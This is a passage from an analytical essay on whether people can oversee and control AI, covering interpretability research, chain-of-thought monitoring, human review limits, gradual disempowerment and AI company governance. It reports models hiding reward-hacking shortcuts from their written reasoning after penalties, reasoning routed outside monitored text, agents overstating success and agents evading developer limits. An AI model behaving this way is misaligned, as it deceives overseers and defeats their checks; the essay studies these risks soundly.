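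The operator understands the machine perfectly in both cases, since he has its equations. He fails for want of a gauge or a dial.

Most people also don't need full controllability. If the growth rate of part 2 were −2 instead of 2, its deviation would shrink by itself, and it would hardly matter that the dial could not affect it. An operator who just wants to be able to switch the machine off needs to reach only one state.

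Nobody can run these rank checks on a language model, because nobody has equations this simple for one. But we can still use the example to ask whether something harmful can grow in an AI system without anyone noticing, and whether anyone who did notice could do something about it.

### What the Conant-Ashby theorem proves

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper by Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant, may seem to prove mathematically that nobody can control a system nobody understands. If every controller had to understand what it controls, people who don't understand AI could not control it.

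The theorem is much narrower. In it, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcomes as uniform as possible. They measure this by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a regulator sometimes responds differently in the same state. If the responses lead to different outcomes, it could do at least as well by sticking to one of them. If they lead to the same outcome, switching between them adds needless complexity. So the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response in the same state.

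A "model" in this theorem is a fixed rule of this kind. The caretaker's heating plan has the settings 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3 for eight kinds of weather. Under the theorem, it counts as a model of the weather, although it treats a day with 4 degrees of cooling exactly like a day with none. The caretaker can follow it without knowing why the weather is cold.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, is among the critics who think people read too much into the title. The proof doesn't show that a regulator must represent how a system works inside, or that it can predict what the system will do next. It also assumes the regulator can respond to the system's true state, although finding out that state is often the hardest part of regulating it. And a "good" regulator may not benefit anyone, since a heater that held a bedroom at exactly 40 degrees would score perfectly.

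People can control a system without understanding it, as they do with an off switch. The best way to keep a program stopped is to cut the power whatever state it is in, and that rule contains no information about the program.

Still, choosing a good rule takes some knowledge of what each response will do, which Snow got by watching patients. A later result, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham's internal model principle of 1976, comes closer to what people want from Conant and Ashby. It shows, roughly, that a controller has to reproduce the pattern of a recurring disturbance if it must keep cancelling that disturbance even when the equipment behaves slightly differently than expected. This is a substantial requirement, but the controller doesn't also have to represent what causes the disturbance.

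### What developers admit

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be concerned. He compared training an AI system to growing a plant, because developers choose the conditions but find the exact structure that emerges hard to predict or explain.

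Amodei was describing a gap in scientific understanding, and he did not conclude from it that nobody controls the models. In a footnote, he lists economies and the development of the human brain among the things people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail.

He did think the ignorance caused problems. Developers who can't see why a model behaves as it does struggle to rule out harmful behaviour that has not appeared yet. They can find a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards, only by stumbling on it. If they suspect a model of deceit, they can't settle the matter by questioning it, because it could lie. Some deployers can't use the models at all because they must be able to explain their decisions, as the law requires of lenders for certain mortgages.

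This is a better argument than the one about what nobody understands. People may well control a model today but have no good way to tell whether they will control it in an untested situation. If control means reliably achieving one's goals, they may have control but lack evidence of it. That evidence matters more when the stakes are higher. A developer that trains a model able to attack other companies' computers needs better evidence than a shop that uses a model to write product descriptions.

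### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to supply some of that evidence by working out what the parts of a model do. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million "features", or recognisable concepts, in one of its models, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion. Researchers had also traced some of the steps models take to reach an answer. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps to activate one for Austin. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

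The features were combinations of many neurons, the small units of a network that each produce a single number. Researchers had turned to combinations because individual neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats and cars. In 2023 an automated project at OpenAI, which Nick Cammarata had started, found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

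In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, announced a change of mind. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job when their positive and negative values are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape found in both.

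Cammarata argues that many neurons seem to respond to a jumble of things because what they detect grew over time. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

The 1.7% and 90% results are not directly comparable, because the models, tools and criteria all changed. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on what one counts as a single job. A more technical study by the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether written descriptions of neurons were useful for prediction. Given a description, an AI judge could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That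 test is fairly easy, because telling a passage about Colorado from a random one is simpler than telling it from a passage about Utah. But the researchers also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the descriptions were wrong.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, came to similar conclusions using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron adds the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

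Others are unconvinced. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes Cammarata's claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

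Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% don't necessarily conflict. People can understand a model's parts without understanding what they do together, just as someone can look up every word of a contract and still miss that two clauses together will make him lose his house. The number of parts matters too. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), pseudonymous researchers who post as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of one) to keep their predictions nearly as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. At one neuron description a second, a person would need more than three days to read the descriptions for a single token in the largest model. AI systems can read them faster, but then people have to trust those systems.

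Researchers also risk finding meaning that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

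For control, the best test of an explanation is whether someone can use it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons to detect harmful text and to change a model's behaviour. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adjusting the neurons changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

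Shone and Dunlap then examined "unlearning", which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead. A developer who looked only at the model's answers would conclude that the danger was gone. Better understanding of the mechanism did improve control here, because it showed that an intervention had not worked.

### Google's accidental penalty

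Reading neurons is slow, so developers mostly monitor models by reading the reasoning that many of them write out before they answer, or by having other AI systems read it. Greenblatt's findings about the motives of the July agents came largely from such reasoning. But the written reasoning is itself an output of the model and may not match what produced the answer. Anthropic published evidence of this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). In another case Fortune describes, a model wrote that it had run a calculation, but Anthropic's researchers found no trace of one inside the model.

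An accident at Google made the problem measurable. In October 2026, the company released its model Gemini 4 Argon, along with *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google disclosed that it had mistakenly penalized a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcuts out of its reasoning, even if it still took them.

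To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

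The penalty changed the words that could reveal shortcuts, so anyone who monitored only those words would have seen a great improvement while the behaviour got worse. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

Google's comparison makes the explanation more credible. In a similar run, Google stopped showing the reasoning to the part of training that gave out penalties, and mentions of shortcuts then stayed roughly constant. This was one small run, though, and even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Monitoring the reasoning is therefore still useful, provided that nobody treats the lack of a mention as proof that the model took no shortcut.

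Nobody needed to understand how the model works internally to avoid or discover this mistake. Google found the discrepancy by comparing what the model wrote with what it did. Developers can therefore make a system easier or harder to observe through how they train and design it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch report, describes a technique called recurrent depth that lets OpenAI's Astra model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. A monitor that reads text will miss that reasoning.

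Developers may also not know how reliable their tools for monitoring a model are. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for that ability did not exist yet.

### What the public knows

Most people will never read a model's reasoning, let alone examine its neurons. Surveys suggest they are fairly confident that they understand AI in general but less confident about the details. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 67% of respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 52% said they knew which products and services used it. These answers measure confidence, which may be misplaced, but they suggest that many people who feel they know what AI is can't tell when they are dealing with it.

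In the Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives*, a majority of Americans surveyed said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. A news report on the findings, *Pew research: Americans want AI out of their personal lives*, gives the figure as 57% and says 61% wanted more control. The question was about people's own lives, so the answers are not evidence that AI systems escape their operators.

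More information might not help much if people distrust everyone who could act on it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% of respondents did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly. Nearly two thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, although 49% used chatbots.

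A system can work properly even if the public doesn't understand it. Airline passengers can't explain how an autopilot works. They leave the details to engineers and inspectors, which works as long as somebody independent checks the aircraft and reports what went wrong after a crash. Similarly, a developer might understand and control its models completely while the public has no idea what they are for.

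The public's ignorance weakens a different kind of control, which citizens are supposed to have over companies and governments. Citizens can vote and complain, for example, but they can't do so sensibly if they don't know what a company has done or which official let it happen. They may punish the wrong firm, demand a rule that already exists, or accept a safety promise that nobody checks.

Interpretability research won't solve that problem, because somebody already knows most of the facts citizens need. Even without having heard of an artificial neuron, a voter can form a sound opinion on whether a company should test hacking agents with nobody watching, but only if someone tells him the company does this.

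## Losing control by handing over decisions

In passive loss of control, people give up control themselves by handing over too many decisions to AI systems. This can happen even if a system stays within its limits and resists nobody, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which got around limits OpenAI had set. Uuk and colleagues left passive loss of control out of their review, so their overall judgement of "weakly plausible" doesn't cover it.

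### How an office loses control step by step

Imagine a county office that pays housing benefit and gives its simplest claims to an AI agent. The agent decides them faster and with fewer mistakes than the staff, so tenants get their money sooner. At this point the office has more control than before, because it is better at achieving its goal.

The office then gives the agent harder claims, and review becomes the bottleneck. A caseworker who used to decide 20 claims a day now has 200 of the agent's decisions to review. For the first few weeks she reads every file. She finds almost nothing wrong and tenants are waiting, so without anyone telling her to stop checking, she starts to read only the agent's summaries and later approves decisions in batches.

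Meanwhile, the office loses the skills and tools it would need to work without the agent. Experienced caseworkers retire, their successors have never decided a claim from scratch, and the office stops paying for its old software. After three years, an auditor finds that the agent has been misreading a rule about disabled tenants. The office could switch the agent off in a second, but then 30,000 tenants would miss their rent payments. It asks the supplier to correct the error, but nobody on staff can tell whether the correction works.

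For most of those three years the office could have prevented this cheaply, for instance by having a few caseworkers decide some claims by hand every week. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to have pilots practise flying by hand.

Skills may fade in much less than three years. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres began using AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a controlled experiment, so another factor, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop.

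### What one reviewer can catch

Suppose a software company's agents make 2,000 changes to its code a day, and one reviewer can check 160 of them, or 8%. If 20 of the changes are harmful and she picks which to check at random, she will find only 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 of them on average, even if she recognises every harmful change she sees. The other 18.4 go through. On nearly one day in five, she won't see any of the harmful changes.

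Random checks are better for finding out how common harmful changes are. In 20 working days she checks 3,200 changes and should find about 32 harmful ones, which is enough to estimate that roughly 1% of all changes are harmful. But these checks would prevent less than a tenth of the harmful changes.

She can prevent more harm by choosing which changes to check. Say that 400 of the changes affect payments or passwords, and that 15 of the 20 harmful ones are among them. If she spends the whole day on those 400, she can check 40% of them and will find 6 harmful changes on average.

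Alternatively, the company could have another AI system read all 2,000 changes. If it flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, that makes 18 harmful and 99 harmless changes, or 117 in total. She can check all of those and still have time for 43 unflagged changes, picked at random.

| What the reviewer checks | Harmful changes found per day | Harmful changes missed | What the company has to trust |
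|---|---|---|---|
| 160 changes at random | 1.6 | 18.4 | That unchecked changes do little damage |
| 160 of the 400 riskiest | 6 | 14 | That it has guessed correctly where the harm is |
| 117 flagged by AI and 43 others | About 18 | About 2 | That the AI reviewer really flags 90% |

Automated review does far better in this example, but only because of the assumption that it catches 90% of harmful changes. The company can measure that rate only on harmful changes it already knows about, and its agents may start making new kinds of mistakes. If the AI reviewer runs on the same model as the agents, both may overlook the same faults. The 43 random checks would find a harmful change that the reviewer missed only about once in 22 working days, so the company would have little evidence of what the reviewer was missing.

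The reviewer can't safely save time by relying on the agents' own reports either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one human researchers had recently invented. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, but the agents overstated their success.

Besides reviewing changes, the company can limit which code the agents may edit, release changes to a few customers first, and keep a way to undo them. With those precautions, two missed changes a day might be tolerable.

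### How well people supervise machines

The example optimistically assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful change she checks. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the example, 1% of changes are harmful. Reading code is a different task, but if the reviewer also missed 30%, her random checks would find 1.1 harmful changes a day instead of 1.6.

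A machine's answer can also influence the person who is supposed to check it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly, and the inexperienced ones 80%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 46% and 20%. Since experience helped, an office that has stopped producing experienced staff will probably catch fewer of the machine's errors.

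Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was already better than the people, adding a person tended to reduce performance. If reviewers are also there to notice when a system is pursuing the wrong goal, removing them would be a mistake, because a test of accuracy on fixed questions doesn't measure how well they do this. But an employer who saw only these results could reasonably conclude that paying people to review a very good system is a waste of money.

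### How much AI developers have handed over

AI developers have delegated much of their own work to AI. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. Human developers review the code after AI writes it. By these figures, the share of Google's new code that people review rather than write has tripled since October 2024.

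In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that parts of AI research are being automated "but humans remain involved", and that AI has not significantly sped up the research as a whole.

The 88% figure is good evidence that people still take part, but weaker evidence that they are in control. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the company counted a change as fully autonomous if people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. If so, the figure measures how often people intervened, not how carefully they checked. A change would count toward the 88% if a programmer gave four instructions and approved the result unread, but not if the programmer gave one instruction and read every line. The remaining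 12% would still be about 240 changes a day at the software company in the example, more than the reviewer could read.

Google DeepMind has also begun to delegate research decisions to AI agents. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents control part of the laboratory's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. The laboratory keeps the agents' reasoning visible to people but has not disclosed how much of the budget they control.

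Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the work on Gemini, says that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, is still far away. Yet he also calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible if the second refers to AI that helps researchers rather than replaces them.

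### Gradual disempowerment

An office that has handed too many decisions to AI can get help from outside, for example from another county's caseworkers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a whole civilisation could hand over too many, and then there would be no one outside to help.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they would function less well if people's needs were neglected entirely. The researchers think this dependence matters more than deliberate influence, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

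A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she pays for it with her own wages. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. The next premise is that AI could replace people in nearly all mental work, which would end the economy's dependence on people.

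| | Why it needs people now | How AI could remove the need | What might follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do most of the work and spend what they earn | AI does the work, and wages dwindle | Firms produce less of what people want |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and tend to die out if they ruin those people | AI systems create, choose and spread ideas | Harmful ideas last longer and go further |
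| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Governments tax AI profits and automate offices and police | Governments have less reason to listen to citizens |

Kulveit and colleagues support the argument about governments with the example of rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources. Such states depend less on their citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Soldiers and police are a further check on governments because they can refuse to fire on a crowd, which automated forces might not do.

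Another premise is that these systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. For example, social media companies test which content is hardest to put down, and AI could search for such content much faster.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy system to correct a failing one can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then rely on the government for their living, and it would no longer depend on their taxes. A company that profits from automation could also spend some of that money lobbying against the tax.

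Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and electricity. Early prosperity would not rule this out. In a simplified model the researchers present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

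The argument depends heavily on the premise that states serve their people because they need them. Pensioners do little paid work, but many democracies spend a lot on them. Norway stayed democratic after it struck oil in 1969. Both cases suggest that votes and laws can protect people whose labour the state could do without. But Norway still needs its citizens' work, and most pensioners have children who pay taxes and who expect to grow old themselves. No state has ever been able to do without its whole population, so past cases can't settle whether the premise is true.

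### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what it would mean for people to lose power to AI. Chin and colleagues summarise the three forms Bales describes:

- **Domination:** AI systems actively exercise power over people, as an automated police force might.
- **Incapacitation:** AI systems undermine people's power to get things worth having. Nobody gives them orders, but they can no longer afford land or electricity.
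- **Disenfranchisement:** AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future, even if everyone is comfortable.

Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, but people could bring about the last two forms by delegating too much. Disenfranchisement is the easiest to miss, because someone with a good income and a pleasant life may not notice that her vote has stopped mattering.

### Whether owners and voters would still be in charge

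People might stop doing the work and still decide what it is for, just as shareholders can control a railway without driving the trains and a minister can direct an army without firing a gun. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee them closely, and that politicians may come to depend on AI to tell them what the law is. They also cite Millidge's argument that ownership doesn't guarantee power. For example, England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, but lost power to entrepreneurs.

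That reply shows only that owners can lose power. A landowner in 1800 had no factory manager who did whatever he was told. If AI managers reported honestly and followed instructions, they might be easier to direct than human managers, who have careers and interests of their own. The objection therefore holds if the AI systems are reliably aligned with their owners, but even then it applies only to people who own something or whose votes still count.

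*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, includes a guess that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing over decisions may not be bad at all, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might decide better and so increase their effective control. That can be true, as it was in the benefits office at first. But the gain lasts only as long as people can tell when the AI stops doing what they want and can then do something about it.

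### Whether people could take decisions back

Another question in the same critique is why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. The benefits office could have reversed each step at the time, and its managers could have hired another experienced caseworker in any month of the three years. But reversing one step is much easier than reversing them all at once. If training new staff takes 18 months and tenants can wait only two weeks for their money, the office can't rebuild its staff in time to help them.

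Kulveit and colleagues add that people may also lose the means of noticing and correcting the problem. They expect firms and countries that keep people in charge to fall behind their competitors. Their proposals include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and a tax on AI revenues, but they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. Their argument may be too pessimistic about problems that people can see, since voters who lose their jobs will notice and will still have votes for some time. It is more convincing about losses of control that come with good service and rising incomes, because few people campaign against those.

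### How fast AI can spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that institutions will hand over decisions so readily. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a technology changes society only as fast as people can reorganise their work around it. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and other safety-critical organisations to adopt AI especially slowly. They also expect more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI, and think companies will want to keep it under control because errors cost them money. In a follow-up later that year, they explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

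This is a strong reply to anyone who expects people to lose their influence within a few years. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument does not depend on speed. Slow adoption helps only if people use the time to maintain their skills and write rules. Adoption can also be quick where few rules stand in the way, as it was among Google's programmers. If supervising AI becomes most people's job, it matters that people in experiments often do it badly. Companies will probably pay to prevent errors that customers complain about, but gradually losing the ability to manage without AI doesn't hurt them until they need that ability.

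*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for another assumption, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. AI development needs chip factories, power stations and stable governments. If disempowerment damaged those, it might slow the AI progress causing it. But that would not help much in the milder version, where the factories run well and people have less say over them.

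### How to tell when delegation has gone too far

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much those systems spend unsupervised. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes similar figures for a single company, such as how much its staff use agents and how many lines of code change. These figures measure how much people have delegated but not whether they could take it back, just as the share of flights on autopilot doesn't measure whether pilots can still land by hand.

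Planting errors is a direct way to test review. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. The benefits office could put 100 wrong decisions a month among the agent's real ones and count how many the staff stop. Counting how often staff overrule the agent would be less informative, because a low number could mean either that the agent makes few mistakes or that nobody is reading its decisions.

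The office could test whether it can reverse the delegation by suspending the agent in one district for a week. It would compare how long the staff took to restore the service without the agent with how long tenants could wait. If the staff miss most planted errors but can take over within days, the office has poor oversight but can still recover. If they catch the errors and can get them corrected, but can't take over that quickly, the office depends on the agent but still directs it. If they can do neither, the office has lost control, even if the agent has not yet made a serious mistake.

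Since nobody can suspend AI across a whole society for a week, the closest test is to see what happens when voters or legislators require AI-run businesses and offices to do something they aren't already doing. If officials can't carry out such decisions, or can't find out whether they were carried out, people have lost control at the level of the whole society, even if they still hold elections.

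Outsiders also need access to the evidence, and developers can withhold it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

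## Who can change a company's course from inside or through its supplies

Readers would have learned more about Anthropic if it had redacted nothing from METR's assessment, but they still would have had no way to make it act differently. That requires power over what the company builds, releases or withdraws. Some such powers are much weaker in practice than a company's charter suggests.

### Formal authority and effective power

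Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. Effective power is the ability to get a decision carried out and keep it from being reversed, given information, speed, cost and the responses of others. The two can belong to different people. For example, a boss who knows less than a subordinate will often approve whatever the subordinate proposes, as Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*.

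Suppose a chief executive brings the board several plans for a new model. Some would be disastrous, so directors who haven't studied the plans would rather accept the executive's proposal than pick one blindly. Let E be the probability that the board understands the plans well enough to choose for itself, and e the probability that the executive does.

| Who understands the plans | What happens | Probability | If E = 0.2 and e = 0.9 |
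|---|---|---|---|
| The board | The board's choice goes ahead | E | 20% |
| Only the executive | The board approves the executive's proposal | (1 − E)e | 72% |
| Neither | No plan goes ahead | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 8% |

The board has formal authority in every row, but in this example the executive makes the real choice 72% of the time. This does no harm when both want the same plan, but the board may never find out when they want different ones.

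Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency give subordinates more real authority. Directors of an AI company face both, since they meet only occasionally and the company may release several models in a few months. They could study each plan more closely, but an executive whom the board often overrules has less reason to work out good plans.

Even a board that has the information it needs may vote for a change and then find that nobody will carry it out.

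### Five tests for a lever

A flour mill hears that a bakery it supplies has a dangerous oven, and considers stopping deliveries until the bakery replaces it. Whether this would work depends on five questions:

- **Does the mill know in time?** It has to hear about the oven before the fire.
- **Does it have the right to act?** The contract has to let it withhold flour.
- **Does it have the means?** Somebody has to be able to stop the trucks.
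- **Can it bear the cost?** It has to survive without the bakery's custom.
- **Will rivals or substitutes undo the effect?** If another mill delivers the next morning, the bakery will keep its oven.

A lever can sometimes work without all five. For example, employees who have no right to halt a project can still refuse to work on it, if enough of them can afford to lose their jobs.

Even a mill that passes every test can only stop the bakery from baking, not run it. Steering takes more knowledge and more kinds of response than stopping, for the same reason that Ashby's caretaker needed many heater settings but would need only one switch to cut the power. Threatening to stop the bakery can be a way to steer it if the demand is simple and the mill can check that it has been met, as with "replace the oven by March" but not "run a careful bakery."

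### Chief executives and founders

The chief executive of a frontier developer passes most of these tests. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Altman can also set the budget, choose the projects and tell staff to do something else.

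In autumn 2026, OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman gave no specific reason, though he mentioned the company's alignment tests and said he expected each new model to be more reliable than the last. The pause is evidence against the strongest version of the steering claim, that even executives can't stop. It is weak evidence that they could stop for long, since outsiders were already testing GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

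Anthropic's seven co-founders also have lasting control of most shareholder votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a single share, held by a company the founders own together, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that new stock can't dilute this share, so the founders would keep their majority even if they gave away 98% of their other shares. If most of the founders can't agree how to use the share, its votes follow the same split as public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

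So other shareholders can't outvote the founders while the founders stay united. But the special share doesn't let the founders elect most of the board, and it can't stop a rival from continuing when Anthropic stops. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as saying that the company won't slow its frontier work unless the rest of the industry does too. On that reading, the founders could slow down but expect to fail the fifth test if they do it alone.

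### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. In October one seat was empty, and the others belonged to a global-health executive, the head of a national-security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

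The Trust could stop a model only indirectly. The trustees would have to learn about it, agree among themselves and persuade their directors or replace them. The directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. The whole process might take weeks, by which time thousands of companies could be using the model.

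*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter before it went public, found that Anthropic had to notify the Trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. It also found that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so his side needed only half the votes. The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

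The Trust may not have the final say. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them, and describes it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Anthropic's filing gives employees a special class of stock with votes on a few limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust can resist the founders or the employees but not both, and the two groups might well side together in a dispute over a product that has made them all rich.

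If the founders left, the balance would change because their special share would lapse while the Trust's remained. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an arrangement that companies once used to fend off hostile takeovers. Ordinary shareholders would also find it harder to change the company's direction quickly.

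### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's equivalent body, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, can act more directly. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Foundation controls the corporation and owns 26% of it. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general lets the Foundation appoint and remove every director of the business. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

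Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, agrees that the Foundation can halt a release. But it points out that although only the Foundation can hire directors, others can also fire them. Directors might therefore worry about displeasing investors as well as the Foundation.

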